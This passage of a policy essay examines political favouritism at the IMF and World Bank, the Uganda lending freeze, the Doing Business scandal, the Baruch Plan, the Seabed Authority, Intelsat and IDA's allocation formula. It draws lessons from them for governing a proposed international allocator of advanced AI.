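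Shihata accepted only part of this. The Bank could deal with governance in the sense of "good order", meaning rules and institutions that work well enough for a country to manage its resources. That covered civil service reform, including measures against corruption, and reform of the laws that businesses depend on. It did not cover whether a country was a kingdom or a republic, which party ran it, or how it conducted its foreign policy. Shihata wrote that deciding how countries should be governed might be "a task for a world government, not the World Bank". He also held that the Bank should not carry political messages for donor governments.

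For borderline cases, Shihata proposed that the Bank consider a political event only if it had a direct economic effect on the Bank's work. Staff would have to establish that effect "in a clear and uncontroversial manner", and it would have to be preponderant, so a minor effect on growth would not be enough. A civil war would qualify because it could stop a government from repaying or prevent the Bank from supervising a project, but a government's contempt for civil and political rights would not qualify by itself.

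This test is demanding on paper, but its results change with what economists believe. In 1996 the Bank's president, James Wolfensohn, attacked the "cancer of corruption" and treated it as an economic and social problem that the Bank was free to tackle. He had a good case, because bribes make roads more expensive and worse. But a campaign against corruption is also highly political, because it threatens the way some ruling parties pay their supporters. The Bank had reclassified a large political subject as an economic one without amending its Articles, much as the IMF did when its staff argued that the chance of repayment depended on courts and electricity prices.

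The rule is also hard to enforce against the governments that own the Bank. Successive general counsels concluded that the Board, on which those governments sit, had no legal remedy when a director voted for unstated political reasons. An American law instructs the US director to oppose most loans to governments that grossly violate human rights. Shihata thought directors could vote as they saw fit, provided they did not tell staff what to propose.

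The founders had expected some of this. In a February 1944 paper, which Shihata quotes, the US Treasury asked whether the Bank could avoid lending mainly for political reasons. The Treasury hoped that expert committees would judge each project and that private investors, who were supposed to provide most of the money, would care only about being repaid. It conceded that no rules would keep politics out entirely and that much would depend on the people in charge. Private investors never took on the role the Treasury had planned.

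### Uganda's suspended loans

In May 2023 Uganda's president, Yoweri Museveni, signed the Anti-Homosexuality Act, which provides for life imprisonment and, in some cases, death. That August the World Bank (2023) said the law "fundamentally contradicts the World Bank Group's values" and stopped new lending to Uganda. As a narrower reason, the Bank said its staff had reviewed their projects in the country and concluded that these needed extra measures to meet its environmental and social standards.

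The Bank resumed lending to Uganda in June 2025, although the law was still in force. A spokesperson told Reuters that the measures in existing projects were now "satisfactory", according to The Citizen's *World Bank to resume Uganda funding after halt over anti-LGBT law*. myGwork's *World Bank resumes lending to Uganda* (2025) reports that the Bank had prepared three new projects, for social protection, education and refugees. Erasing 76 Crimes (2025), a news site on gay rights, quotes a letter describing the measures. Organisations running Bank projects had to improve their complaints procedures, accept closer monitoring (in some cases by outsiders) and agree not to discriminate.

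There is a strong case that the Bank broke its own rule in 2023. What a country punishes as a crime is plainly a political affair, and the Bank began its statement with its values, which are not a ground for decisions under the Articles. It stopped all new loans to the government, even for projects with little risk of discrimination, but went on lending to other countries that imprison people for gay sex. Under Shihata's test, staff would have had to show a preponderant economic effect, and the Bank did not try to do so in its statement.

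The Bank's history also counts against it. In 1966 the UN General Assembly asked it to stop lending to South Africa, because of apartheid, and to Portugal, which was fighting to keep its African colonies. The Bank refused, citing the ban on political activity. If apartheid was too political for the Bank to consider, it is hard to see why Uganda's law was not. The Ugandan government described the freeze as "uncalled for", according to New Vision's *Uganda welcomes World Bank lifting loan freeze*.

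The case for the Bank rests on a different article, which requires it to ensure that borrowers use loans for their intended purpose. If it pays for a clinic, it needs to know that the clinic can treat everyone it is meant to treat. The Ugandan law also punishes "promoting" homosexuality, so a nurse who offered HIV services to gay men could reasonably worry about prosecution. The Bank had also paused loans to the whole country before because of problems inside projects. The World Bank's *Statement* (2017) announced the end of that pause, which the Bank attributed to poor implementation and weak compliance with its safeguards.

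The way the freeze ended supports the Bank too. If the Bank was trying to force Uganda to repeal the law, it gave up its leverage without succeeding. It asked for changes inside its projects, got them, and resumed lending. Monitoring those projects does not help gay Ugandans outside them, such as a tenant evicted by his landlord. Africanews' *World Bank resumes Uganda loans after anti-gay law freeze* (2025) reports that rights organisations questioned the decision to resume lending.

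The risk to projects probably justified holding back loans for health and education until the safeguards were ready. That risk does not fully explain freezing all loans, and the statement's wording suggests that the Bank objected to the law itself. Many people would think it right to object. But the rule was supposed to keep the Bank from making that choice, and it could not when the same decision had both a political reason and a defensible technical one.

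### Seats that rotate

We cannot tell from a single dispute whether the two institutions favour some countries over others. The obvious test is to compare loans to countries friendly to the United States, the largest shareholder in both, with loans to other countries, but friendly countries also differ in other ways. For instance, their governments may like free markets more and so need less persuading to adopt the reforms the IMF wants.

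Researchers can get round this problem by comparing the same country on and off the United Nations Security Council. Besides its five permanent members, the council has ten elected ones, who serve for two years and cannot stand again immediately. Each region has a fixed number of seats, and African governments in particular tend to take turns. A seat therefore makes a country's vote valuable to the United States for a short time, for reasons that have little to do with the country's debts or inflation. Researchers call this a natural experiment because the seats are assigned roughly as they would be if a scientist had chosen the countries at random.

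Temporary seats on the UN Security Council aren't assigned entirely at random. Brazil and Japan win them far more often than their neighbours, and about a fifth of elections are contested. A government that campaigns for a seat may also be seeking more foreign money. But the benefits fade when the term ends, which a lasting change in a country's ambitions would not explain. The seats clearly have some value to the US government, since American aid to a country rises by 59% on average while it is on the council.

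*Development aid and international politics* (Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland, 2009) used this method on 157 countries between 1970 and 2004. It found that council members received more World Bank projects than they otherwise would have, but not larger loans. *Global Horse Trading* (Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland, 2008) covered 197 countries between 1951 and 2004 and found that council members were also more likely to be in an IMF programme, even after allowing for their economic and political circumstances.

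Painful conditions can make an IMF loan less attractive, so the same three researchers went on to examine the terms. Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland (2013), in *Politics and IMF Conditionality*, used data on 314 IMF programmes in 101 countries from 1992 to 2008. On average, ordinary borrowers had 8.3 conditions tested per quarter and council members had 6.6. After the researchers allowed for the size of the loan, American aid, several economic measures and lasting differences between countries, council members had about two and a half to three fewer conditions per quarter, or roughly 30% fewer.

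Council members mainly got fewer prior actions and performance criteria, the conditions most likely to delay the money. Their conditions still covered an average of 9.3 policy areas, compared with 10.2 for other borrowers, and this difference could easily be chance. The reduction was clearer for the cheap loans the IMF makes to poor countries than for its standard loans. The main result holds in every version of the analysis, though in some versions it is statistically significant only by a lenient standard.

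The individual cases that Dreher and colleagues describe are less convincing than the averages. While Kenya was on the council in 1997 and 1998, it voted with the United States, Britain and France on 126 of 127 resolutions. Its IMF programme averaged two conditions per quarter, compared with 3.75 to 5.25 in its other programmes. But the IMF suspended lending to Kenya in mid-1997 because of corruption, which does not suggest favourable treatment. A suspended programme has fewer reviews and so fewer conditions to test, and dividing those conditions by all twelve quarters makes the programme look lenient.

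The timing of Zimbabwe's IMF programme is more suspicious. The United States wanted Zimbabwe's vote on two UN resolutions about Iraq, one on 26 August 1992 and the other on 2 October. The programme began between the two votes, on 11 September, and Zimbabwe voted for both resolutions. The IMF required only two prior actions, compared with about eight in the average programme. The journalist John Pilger reported that Zimbabwe had been threatened with extra IMF conditions if it did not vote as the United States wanted. John Bolton, then the American official responsible for the UN, recalled political pressure over important votes but did not recall the IMF being used to apply it.

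Later evidence on how members of the UN Security Council voted supports the idea of an exchange more strongly than evidence that they held a seat. Between 1946 and 2015, allies of the United States that voted with it received more American aid. Less friendly countries that voted with it received IMF and World Bank loans instead, and members that voted against it received neither. American voters might object to direct aid for an unfriendly government, but few would notice an IMF loan.

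### Getting your way with 17% of the vote

In *The Scope of IMF Conditionality*, Stone (2008) tries to explain how the United States exercised so much influence at the IMF with only about 17% of the votes. Stone argues that the IMF has two sets of rules. Formal rules, which work by consensus, apply most of the time, but informal rules let the United States take over a particular case when it cares enough.

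The IMF's formal procedure leaves room for political influence. The Executive Board almost always decides unanimously, and directors cannot amend a proposed loan because staff have already negotiated it with the borrower. Anyone who wants to change the terms must talk to management and staff before the Board meets. This favors the United States, which has more diplomats and better information than other members and hosts the IMF's headquarters in Washington. Smaller shareholders mostly go along because they agree with the United States about ordinary economic policy and want to keep it committed to the IMF.

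Stone tested this on IMF programmes from the 1990s and early 2000s. Countries that received American aid were 39% more likely to have a programme approved, while aid from other rich countries made no discernible difference. Recipients of American aid also faced conditions on fewer subjects, but only if they were at least as financially vulnerable as the average borrower, with debt payments of at least 18% of exports and at least a tenth of their debt due within a year. In ordinary cases, IMF staff adjusted conditions to local circumstances and the United States did not intervene.

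On this account, the United States uses its influence to get its friends lighter terms, not to impose heavier ones on others, but there are exceptions. Zimbabwe was threatened with heavier terms, if Pilger's report was right, and the market-opening conditions set for South Korea in 1997 are another likely exception.

The World Bank seems to work differently. In *Pleasing the Principal*, Clark and Dolan (2020) examined the conditions, or required policy changes, that governments had to meet between 2005 and 2018 before receiving the Bank's general budget loans, which make up about a quarter of its lending. Countries that moved away from the United States in important UN General Assembly votes got more conditions. Going from the closest position to the most distant meant about 30% more conditions, covering about 60% more policy areas.

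A seat on the Security Council, American aid and a seat on the Bank's own board made no difference to these terms. Nobody Clark and Dolan interviewed at the Bank could recall the United States asking for easier conditions for a friendly government. An official who had represented the United States at both institutions remembered ambassadors calling about IMF agreements but never about the Bank's conditions, which were usually milder. Clark and Dolan think the Bank's staff anticipate what the United States, its largest shareholder, wants. About a quarter of the staff are American, and others may share American views or worry about the Bank's funding from Congress. They might hurry a loan to a friendly government, leaving room for fewer reforms.

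This is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. When Clark and Dolan dropped every case with missing data, over 40% of the total, the effect on the number of conditions was no longer statistically significant, though the effect on the range of subjects was. A change of government could also produce the pattern without favouritism. For example, a new finance minister who believes in free markets may already be making the reforms the Bank wants, while the new foreign minister votes with Washington.

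### Whether a country gets money, and on what terms

The findings look less contradictory once the decision to lend is separated from the terms of the loan:

| Political tie | Institution | Does the country get money more easily? | Does it get easier terms? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security Council seat | IMF | Yes, more often in a programme | About 30% fewer conditions, on nearly as many subjects |
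| Security Council seat | World Bank | More projects, but not larger loans | No effect found |
| American aid | IMF | Programme 39% more likely to be approved | Fewer subjects, for vulnerable borrowers only |
| UN votes close to the United States | IMF | No effect on approval in Stone's data | Fewer conditions in earlier research |
| UN votes close to the United States | World Bank | More money in earlier research | Fewer subjects, and probably fewer conditions |

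A political tie helps a country get money in most of these comparisons. The evidence that ties also bring easier terms is more mixed. It is strongest at the IMF, where conditions hurt most and governments therefore have the most reason to seek political help. The studies of terms cover only countries that got a loan. If political ties also help weaker applicants get loans, those applicants would normally need more conditions, and a simple comparison would understate how leniently the IMF treats politically connected borrowers.

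Other researchers broadly agree about the IMF. *The International Monetary Fund* (Steinwand and Stone, 2007) reviewed the statistical studies and found substantial evidence that major shareholders influenced every stage, from joining a programme to enforcing its conditions. Findings on the World Bank are more mixed, and Clark and Dolan themselves cite a 2018 study by Malik and Stone as one that did not find geopolitical influence.

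### Seven places for China

For the World Bank's *Doing Business* index, a team ranked about 190 economies each year on how easy their rules made it to run a company, using measures such as the number of days needed to register one. Governments cared a good deal about the results, even though the index had no money to give out and so seemed an unlikely target for political pressure. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, wanted his country in the top 50.

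In the edition that the Bank published in October 2017, China ranked 78th, the same as the year before. An earlier draft had put it 85th. The law firm WilmerHale, which the Bank's board hired to investigate, concluded in September 2021 that Kristalina Georgieva, the Bank's chief executive, and aides to its president, Jim Yong Kim, had pressed the team to improve China's score. Chinese officials had repeatedly complained about the country's ranking, and the Bank's leaders were negotiating a capital increase that needed China's support. The team went back over its data on starting a business, legal rights and taxes, and made enough changes to raise China seven places.

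Georgieva, who was head of the IMF by the time of the report, denied acting improperly. The IMF's board reviewed the evidence and decided that it did not conclusively show that she had, and she kept her job. The Bank abandoned the index.

China had less than 5% of the Bank's votes at the time, so a member can have influence without being the largest shareholder if the institution badly wants something from it. People under pressure could improve China's score without inventing it outright, because an index of this kind depends on hundreds of judgements, such as how to read a law or which typical company to consider, and they could reconsider the ones that would help. A ranking with a number beside every country looks more objective than a loan decision, so interference in it is harder to notice.

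### How much of the lending politics explains

Defenders of the two institutions can reasonably reply that most lending has nothing to do with politics. In Stone's data, a country with foreign currency reserves one standard deviation above the average was 54% less likely to apply for an IMF programme. The World Bank uses a formula to divide most of its cheapest money among poor countries. Even a country with a Security Council seat faced about 70% of the usual number of conditions.

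A rough calculation supports them. Council members account for about a tenth of Clark and Dolan's observations. If they also made up a tenth of IMF borrowers, and each got 30% fewer conditions, the IMF would impose only 3% fewer conditions in total. Political favours may not waste much money either. *The costs of favoritism* (Dreher, Klasen and colleagues, 2010) compared the Bank's own ratings of completed projects and found that projects for council members were, on average, no more likely than others to get a poor rating.

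However, the 3% figure understates total political influence. Researchers study council seats because they are easy to analyse, not because they are Washington's main concern. A country with an American military base may matter to Washington for decades without ever joining the council. Stone found that among the countries receiving the most American aid, that aid affected the scope of conditions more than any other factor did.

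Need and economic policy therefore probably explain most of who borrows and most of the conditions the IMF and the World Bank set. Politics explains a modest part overall, but a large part of how the two institutions treat a few important countries in serious trouble. They have been more neutral than cynics would expect of institutions owned by governments, but the rule against political decisions has worked poorly when it is needed most, which is when a powerful member badly wants such a decision.

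### What members of an AI allocator could influence

Forethought's draft treaty gives the United States 52% of the equity in the AI project, and critics would want to reduce that share. The IMF's experience suggests that a smaller share would not be enough to keep the United States from getting its way. Like the IMF's board, an allocator's board would vote on proposals that its staff had prepared, and the member with the most expertise and the best contacts could shape those proposals before the vote. Few people can evaluate a frontier AI system, and many of those who can work for American companies. If an allocator hired them, its staff might share American assumptions about which countries are safe, even without pressure from Washington.

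Members could use these routes to help a friendly country get access, for example by having its application reviewed first or its security problems described as minor. They could also get it better terms, such as a newer model, more computing capacity or fewer inspections. These favours would matter most to countries that needed AI urgently, just as American help at the IMF mattered most to countries whose debts were about to fall due. A government waiting for AI to repair its banks' software might trade a UN vote for an earlier place in the queue.

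An assessment of whether a country can use AI safely would be especially open to the kind of pressure WilmerHale described, because the evidence would often support more than one rating. If the allocator needed that country's chip factories or electricity, its managers would have a reason to ask the assessors to reconsider the rating.

Stone argues that the United States restrains itself at the IMF because other countries would stop cooperating if it intervened too often. That restraint depends on those countries having alternatives, so an allocator of advanced AI with no rival could show much more favouritism without losing their cooperation.

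Outsiders would also find the favouritism harder to detect. Dreher and colleagues could count the IMF's conditions because the Fund, after decades of secrecy, has published nearly all its loan agreements since 1999 and keeps a database of their conditions. Clark and Dolan obtained the World Bank's data by asking for it. An allocator would have a better excuse for secrecy than either institution, since a published list of the weaknesses in a country's data centres would help anyone planning to break into them. A country that the allocator turned down might never learn whether its security was really worse than that of a country the allocator accepted.

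## What happened to earlier plans for one authority over a strategic technology or resource?

The IMF and the World Bank mostly allocate money, but an AI allocator would control the technology itself. Governments have tried before to create international bodies with that kind of control. One planned for atomic energy never opened, and one for the deep seabed lost most of its economic powers before it began work. A third, Intelsat, ran a satellite network for 37 years and then became a private company.

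### Atomic energy and who gets the power stations

In March 1946 an American government committee completed the *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*. People usually call it the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, after Dean Acheson, the under-secretary of state who chaired the committee, and David Lilienthal, who led the advisers who wrote it. Lilienthal ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a publicly owned power producer. The advisers included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer.

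The advisers had concluded that inspection alone would not stop countries from making bombs. A reactor that produces heat for electricity can also produce plutonium, so inspectors would have to work out what its owner intended. The advisers instead wanted an Atomic Development Authority to own and run everything dangerous. Anyone else who opened a uranium mine would then be breaking the law, whatever the uranium was for, and that is much easier to check than intent. Plans to forbid large AI training runs outside a single project rely on the same idea.

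The dangerous activities were mining uranium, enriching it, making plutonium and researching bombs. Countries and companies could do most other things under licence. They could make radioactive tracers for medicine, run small research reactors, and generate electricity in reactors that burned "denatured" fuel, which the advisers believed would be hard to turn into a bomb. The Authority would lease them this fuel. But the plants that made the fuel would generate about as much power as the reactors that burned it, so the Authority, an international body meant to prevent war, would own about half of the new atomic power industry.

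Lilienthal's group expected its plan to raise policy questions beyond security, with "the most serious social, economic, and political implications", such as how to compensate mine owners and which mines to work if the world did not need them all. The group thought these questions were manageable and wanted to leave as much as possible in national and private hands.

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed distributing dangerous nuclear plants among countries to maintain a military balance. All the existing plants were in the United States, so other countries had to trust American intentions or build their own. If the Authority spread its plants across several countries, a country that seized those on its soil would gain little, because its rivals would have similar plants on theirs. It would also need a year or more to make enough bombs to affect a war. A country with plenty of coal might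 therefore get a large power station for strategic reasons while a country short of electricity got none. The host government could choose the site within its borders and decide who received the power.

The advisers suggested allocating the safer plants by competitive bidding. Countries with expensive coal would bid more for an atomic power station than countries with cheap coal, so the plants would go where they saved the most fuel. But the winning country would hand much of its saving to the Authority, and a country too poor to use much electricity would lose to a richer one that paid the same for coal. Both rules would have decided which countries got cheap power, so the choice between them was economic policy even though the first rule had a military purpose.

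The advisers also expected new discoveries to shift the line between safe and dangerous activities, and wondered how the Authority would take back an activity it had already left to countries. Scientists later established that almost any mixture of plutonium isotopes can make a bomb, so a strict Authority would have had to take over reactors that the report classed as safe.

### What Baruch changed and why the Soviet Union refused

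President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier who had advised earlier presidents, to present the plan to the United Nations. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, Truman trusted Baruch to defend American interests and would not give up American bombs without a guarantee that the Soviet Union could not build its own.

*The Baruch Plan* (1946), a speech Baruch gave on 14 June 1946, kept most of the economic design and added penalties. It called for "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for offences such as seizing one of the Authority's plants, and no country would be able to use its Security Council veto to protect itself. Carnegie Endowment (2005) says the automatic punishment went much further than Acheson and Lilienthal had recommended. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only once the controls were working.

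Baruch also promised "as little interference as may be" with countries' economic plans, but the promise applied only once the Authority controlled the field through ownership, licences and management.

In February 1947, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, accused the United States of seeking a monopoly, demanded a ban on atomic weapons before any system of control, and defended the veto (UN Security Council, *Security Council Official Records*, 1947). On 5 March he added an economic objection, arguing that the Soviet Union could expect a hostile majority on the control body and could not let that majority decide the fate of its industry. By June 1948 he was calling the plan a kind of international trust in which "American financial and industrial monopolies would exercise command as they think fit" (UN Security Council, *Security Council Official Records*, 1948). Another Soviet delegate,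 Andrei Vyshinsky, said the control body could easily paralyse the development of many countries.

The Soviet economic objection was reasonable, because the state planned its own electricity supply and a foreign board that chose where to build power stations would have shared in that planning. Soviet diplomats could also expect to be outvoted, since the United States had far more allies at the UN than they did.

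The Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy would very likely have failed even without its economic powers. OSTI's *International Control*, a history from the US Department of Energy, gives more weight to the American refusal to surrender the bomb without adequate controls and the Soviet refusal to surrender the veto. The Soviet Union's own draft treaty would have required countries to destroy all atomic weapons within three months, long before anyone could have checked that they had. Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable, according to the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents. They were also building a bomb as fast as they could.

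Most other governments accepted those powers, but few of the countries that voted for the plan had an atomic industry to lose. The UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved the plan at the end of 1946, with the Soviet Union abstaining, and the General Assembly endorsed a later version in 1948.

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. *You need to know about the Baruch Plan* records that the commission ended in 1952 and that a much weaker body, the International Atomic Energy Agency, followed in 1957. The agency mainly inspects plants that countries own themselves, but it also has a small reserve of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan, which it opened in 2019 for countries that lose their normal supply.

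The Authority never ran a plant, so its history provides no evidence about whether a working allocator would abuse its position. Coal could also substitute for atomic power, which would have limited the damage if the Authority had abused its position.

### A mining company for mankind

The seabed plan was openly about economics. In the 1960s mining companies became interested in nodules, potato-sized lumps on the ocean floor that contain nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese. Most of them lie beyond any country's waters. In 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the UN, proposed that these minerals should be the common heritage of mankind. Developing countries were then pressing for a "New International Economic Order" that would give them more control over trade and technology, and they wanted to run the seabed on the same principles.

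The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea gave developing countries much of what they wanted. It provided for an International Seabed Authority that would license mining, collect payments and share the benefits. The authority would also limit production, to protect countries that mined the same metals on land.

The limit allowed seabed miners to supply the growth in world nickel demand over the five years before mining began, plus 60% of the growth after that. If the world used 700,000 tonnes of nickel at the start of those five years and demand grew by 3% a year, the limit in the first year of mining would be about 126,000 tonnes. The Authority would reserve 38,000 tonnes for its own mining company, the Enterprise.

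An AI allocator would surely receive similar requests. A country that relied on call centres for much of its income might ask it to limit how much of that work AI could do, and the request would be as understandable as Zambia's interest in protecting its copper mines.

The Enterprise was to compete with private companies, which had to help it. A company that wanted to mine had to propose an area big enough for two mines. The Authority would choose one half and keep it for the Enterprise or for developing countries, so the company had reason to make the halves equally valuable. The company also had to sell the Enterprise mining technology on fair commercial terms if the Enterprise could not buy it on the open market. Governments would lend half the cost of the Enterprise's first mine without interest and guarantee its borrowing for the rest.

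The United States voted against the convention in 1982 and refused to sign it. President Reagan objected to the limits on production and the compulsory sale of private technology. He also objected that the United States would have too little influence over decisions and that other countries could amend the rules without its consent. West Germany and Britain did not sign either. These countries had much of the technology, and the Authority would have needed their money.

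By the early 1990s metal prices were low, seabed mining looked decades away, and many developing countries had become more favourable to markets. Enough of them had ratified the convention for it to take effect in November 1994, but most rich countries were still outside. An agreement adopted that July rewrote the mining rules:

| Power in the 1982 convention | After the 1994 agreement |
|---|---|
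| Limits on production | Gone, with financial help for poor countries that seabed mining harms |
| Compulsory sale of technology | Gone, though the Enterprise may buy technology or form joint ventures |
| An Enterprise that governments pay for | No duty to pay, and joint ventures to begin with |
| Decisions by a large majority | Groups of countries with special interests can block them, and the United States gets a guaranteed council seat if it joins |
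| Half of each proposed area reserved | Kept |
| Duty to share the benefits | Kept |

After the members gave up most of what Reagan disliked, Germany, Britain and Japan joined, but the United States did not, because the Senate never approved the treaty. In April 2025 President Trump told officials to speed up permits for mining the international seabed under American law, without going through the Authority.

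They have yet to agree on how to share the money. The Authority's Finance Committee has worked on formulas that start from each country's population and give more weight to people in poorer countries. One way to write such a formula is

share of country *i* = P_i (1 / y_i)^e ÷ the same quantity summed over all countries

where P is population, y is income per person and e measures how strongly the formula favours the poor. Suppose two countries have equal populations, but people in one earn a quarter as much. If e is 0, the two get the same amount. If e is 0.5, the poorer country gets twice as much, and if e is 1, it gets four times as much. No geologist or accountant can say which value is right.

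The committee has considered putting the money into a common fund instead, partly because each country's share might be very small. When the Authority's session ended in July 2025, its members had adopted neither a sharing formula nor the regulations for commercial mining.

The delay did them little harm because no commercial mine was operating. The lack of an existing industry is also the main weakness of the seabed as a guide to AI. Developing countries gave up production limits on an industry that did not exist, whereas members of an AI allocator would be arguing over money that AI companies already earn.

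### Intelsat and the price of a telephone call

The satellite consortium had the least ambitious purpose of the three, which was to carry telephone calls and television between continents. It allocated satellite capacity, contracts to build satellites, and the return on its members' money. Under the interim agreement of 1964, forecasts of telephone traffic determined each member's investment and votes. The United States had 60% of the votes, western Europe 30.5%, and Canada, Japan and Australia together 8.5%. Important decisions needed at least 12.5 percentage points in addition to the American share, so some European members had to agree.

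Europeans nevertheless complained of American economic control. Comsat, a private American company, both represented the United States and managed the whole system. It bought the early satellites from American manufacturers, so European members helped pay for an industry that competed with their own. From 1965, the United States also had a policy of not helping other countries build rival satellites. When France and West Germany built one called Symphonie, the United States agreed to launch it in 1974 only if they used it for experiments and not for business. That condition helped persuade European governments to pay for their own rocket, Ariane.

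The 1964 agreement was easier to accept because it was temporary. Talks on a permanent agreement began in 1969, and it took effect in 1973. It reset each member's investment share every year to match that member's use of the satellites, capped any one member's votes, and gradually replaced Comsat with an international staff. By the mid-1980s the American share had fallen to roughly a quarter.

Intelsat matched each member's ownership share to its use of the system, which removed much of the reason to fight over prices. A member that accounted for 3% of use paid 3% of the charges, put up 3% of the capital and received 3% of the return. If Intelsat raised its total charges by $100 million, that member would pay $3 million more and get about $3 million back. A member whose ownership share exceeds its share of use can gain from higher prices. The United States could be in that position under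 Forethought's draft, which fixes the US equity share at 52% however much AI the country uses.

Intelsat still made some economic policy through its prices. It charged every country the same for the same service, so revenue from the busy Atlantic routes helped pay for little-used ones in Africa and the Pacific. Members could set up separate international systems, but they first had to consult Intelsat about whether these would cause it "significant economic harm". Its findings were not binding, and regional systems for Europe and the Arab countries went ahead.

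Competition eventually undermined the arrangement. In 1984 Reagan decided that private international satellites were in the American national interest. The first went up in 1988, the same year a fibre-optic cable opened across the Atlantic. The new competitors could concentrate on the profitable routes, while Intelsat was slow to respond because it needed agreement among more than a hundred governments. American rivals also complained about its legal privileges. In 2000 Congress passed a law that would restrict Intelsat's business in the United States unless it became private, and it did so in 2001. A small intergovernmental body remained to ensure that the company kept serving poor and remote countries.

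Intelsat's success is encouraging, but satellite telephone service was unusually easy to share. A telephone network becomes more useful as more countries join, so the United States had a commercial reason to let everyone in. Wider access adds less to AI's usefulness, and a country may even prefer that its competitors go without it. Sharing AI could also help someone make a pathogen, a risk that sharing telephone service did not raise.

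### The powers that lasted

Governments resisted most when an authority could take over an industry, force a company to sell its technology or limit the company's output. They accepted weaker powers more readily. Inspectors still visit nuclear plants, and the Seabed Authority still licenses exploration and reserves sites. The duty to share benefits has also survived, perhaps because nobody has yet had to pay anything under it.

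A country's objections depended heavily on whether it expected to be outvoted. In 1946 the United States proposed that an international body control the world's uranium. In 1982 it objected to much less interference with mining companies by a body in which developing countries would have most of the votes. The Soviet Union and the European members of Intelsat were also in the minority when they complained about economic control. Powerful countries that could not block an AI allocator's decisions would probably raise the same objection, even if its rules were reasonable.

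Rules modelled on business practice seem to have been easier to accept. Intelsat's members paid for what they used and earned a return, and the seabed treaty attracted most rich countries once it relied more on markets. The evidence is weak, because Intelsat offered an immediate service that its members wanted, while the atomic plan had to deal with weapons. Business rules also do little to protect small investors. Intelsat's rules gave one country most of the votes in 1964, and the other members had to wait years to change that.

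The Europeans renegotiated from a reasonably strong position because their traffic was growing and they could build their own satellites. Forethought's draft likewise starts with an interim treaty, to be replaced within five years of AGI's arrival or in 2045, whichever comes first. If AGI had by then made the United States much stronger and the other members dependent on the project, those members would have less bargaining power than the Europeans had in 1969.

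## Can a formula keep allocation a technical matter?

The members of an AI allocator could avoid much of this bargaining by agreeing at the start on a formula that sets each country's share from published numbers such as its population. Several institutions already divide money this way, and the idea appeals to people who want allocation to be a technical matter.

"Technical" can mean at least three things here. A rule is mechanical if it leaves no discretion to the people who apply it, so any two of them with the same data would reach the same answer. It is value-free if choosing it required no judgement about who deserves what. It is insulated if members cannot change the outcome by putting pressure on anyone. A lottery for school places is mechanical, and it is well insulated if the draw takes place in public. But it is not value-free, because somebody chose to allocate places by luck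 rather than by exam results.

### How the World Bank's fund for poor countries shares its money

The International Development Association (IDA) is the part of the World Bank that gives grants and very cheap loans to 78 poor countries. Donors replenish its funds every three years. A country generally qualifies if it cannot borrow on market terms and its income per person is below the World Bank's cut-off, which is $1,365 for the 2027 fiscal year.

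IDA (2025) sets out the formula for the round that began in July 2025. It has two steps:

rating = 0.24 × policy + 0.68 × governance + 0.08 × projects

allocation is proportional to rating^3 × population × (income per person)^−0.125

World Bank staff score each country from 1 to 6 on sixteen criteria. "Policy" averages the scores for economic management, structural policies such as trade and banking, and social inclusion. "Governance" covers property rights, budgeting, tax collection, public administration and corruption. "Projects" reflects how many of IDA's existing projects in the country are in trouble. Each country also gets a base allocation of about $20 million a year, which matters mainly to very small states.

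Because of the exponent of 3, a country with twice another's rating gets eight times as much money if the two are otherwise alike. Income has little effect, since a country half as rich as another gets only 9% more.

Rwanda and Burundi make a convenient comparison because they are neighbours with about 14 million people each. In the World Bank's *2024 IDA CPIA*, a table of country scores, Rwanda has 3.9 for governance and Burundi 2.4. If we leave out the project scores and use the substitute weights that IDA has for such cases, the two ratings are 4.01 and 2.68. Income per person is roughly $1,000 in Rwanda and $250 in Burundi. Suppose these two countries alone shared $1 billion, with no base allocation:

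| Exponent on rating | Exponent on income | Rwanda | Burundi |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (IDA now) | −0.125 | $737 million | $263 million |
| 5 (IDA until 2014) | −0.125 | $862 million | $138 million |
| 3 | −0.25 (IDA until 1996) | $702 million | $298 million |
| 3 | −0.9 (Caribbean Development Bank) | $489 million | $511 million |

IDA cut the exponent on the rating from 5 to 4 in 2014, then to 3 in 2017 to send more money to the poorest countries. In the example, the two cuts together nearly double Burundi's money, although nothing in Burundi has changed. The exponents in the table come from the World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *Evaluation of the International Development Association Country Allocation System* (2026), which compares IDA with other development banks. The other banks' formulas also combine need with performance, but in quite different proportions.

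The formula is clearly not value-free, though its defenders could answer that the exponents follow from evidence about where aid works. The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group cites a 2000 study by the economists Craig Burnside and David Dollar, which found that aid raised growth only in countries with good policies. The result disappeared when other economists later added more years and countries to the data. Even if it had held up, IDA would still have had to judge how much extra growth in Rwanda would justify giving less to people in Burundi who are four times poorer.

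The formula is only partly mechanical, because somebody has to decide whether a country's public administration deserves a 2.5 or a 3. If staff raised Burundi's score by half a point on one of the five governance criteria, its allocation would increase by about 8%. Half a point on all five would increase it by 43%. Reviewers at the Bank compare scores across countries before they become final, and *G24 Policy Brief 34* (2024), from the G-24, a group of developing countries, describes how staff adjusted ratings at that stage. The review probably makes the scores more consistent, but it also gives staff another opportunity to change them.

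Political pressure can affect the scores, which come from the same institution whose loan conditions seem to vary with countries' UN votes. Donors can also influence allocation without changing the scores, because they decide how much money there is to divide and negotiate the formula each time they refill the fund. The United States cut its pledge for the current round from $4 billion to $3.2 billion after a change of president, according to the Center for Global Development's *The ABCs of the IFIs*.

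### The money outside the formula

IDA has gradually moved money out of the formula. The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group calculates that the formula distributed 91.5% of IDA's resources in the round that began in 2008 and 58.1% in the current one. Most of the rest goes through special funds for purposes such as regional projects, refugees and crises, each with its own eligibility rules. The Bank's internal auditors found in 2025 that managers had no mechanism to confirm that applicants to these funds met all the mandatory rules.

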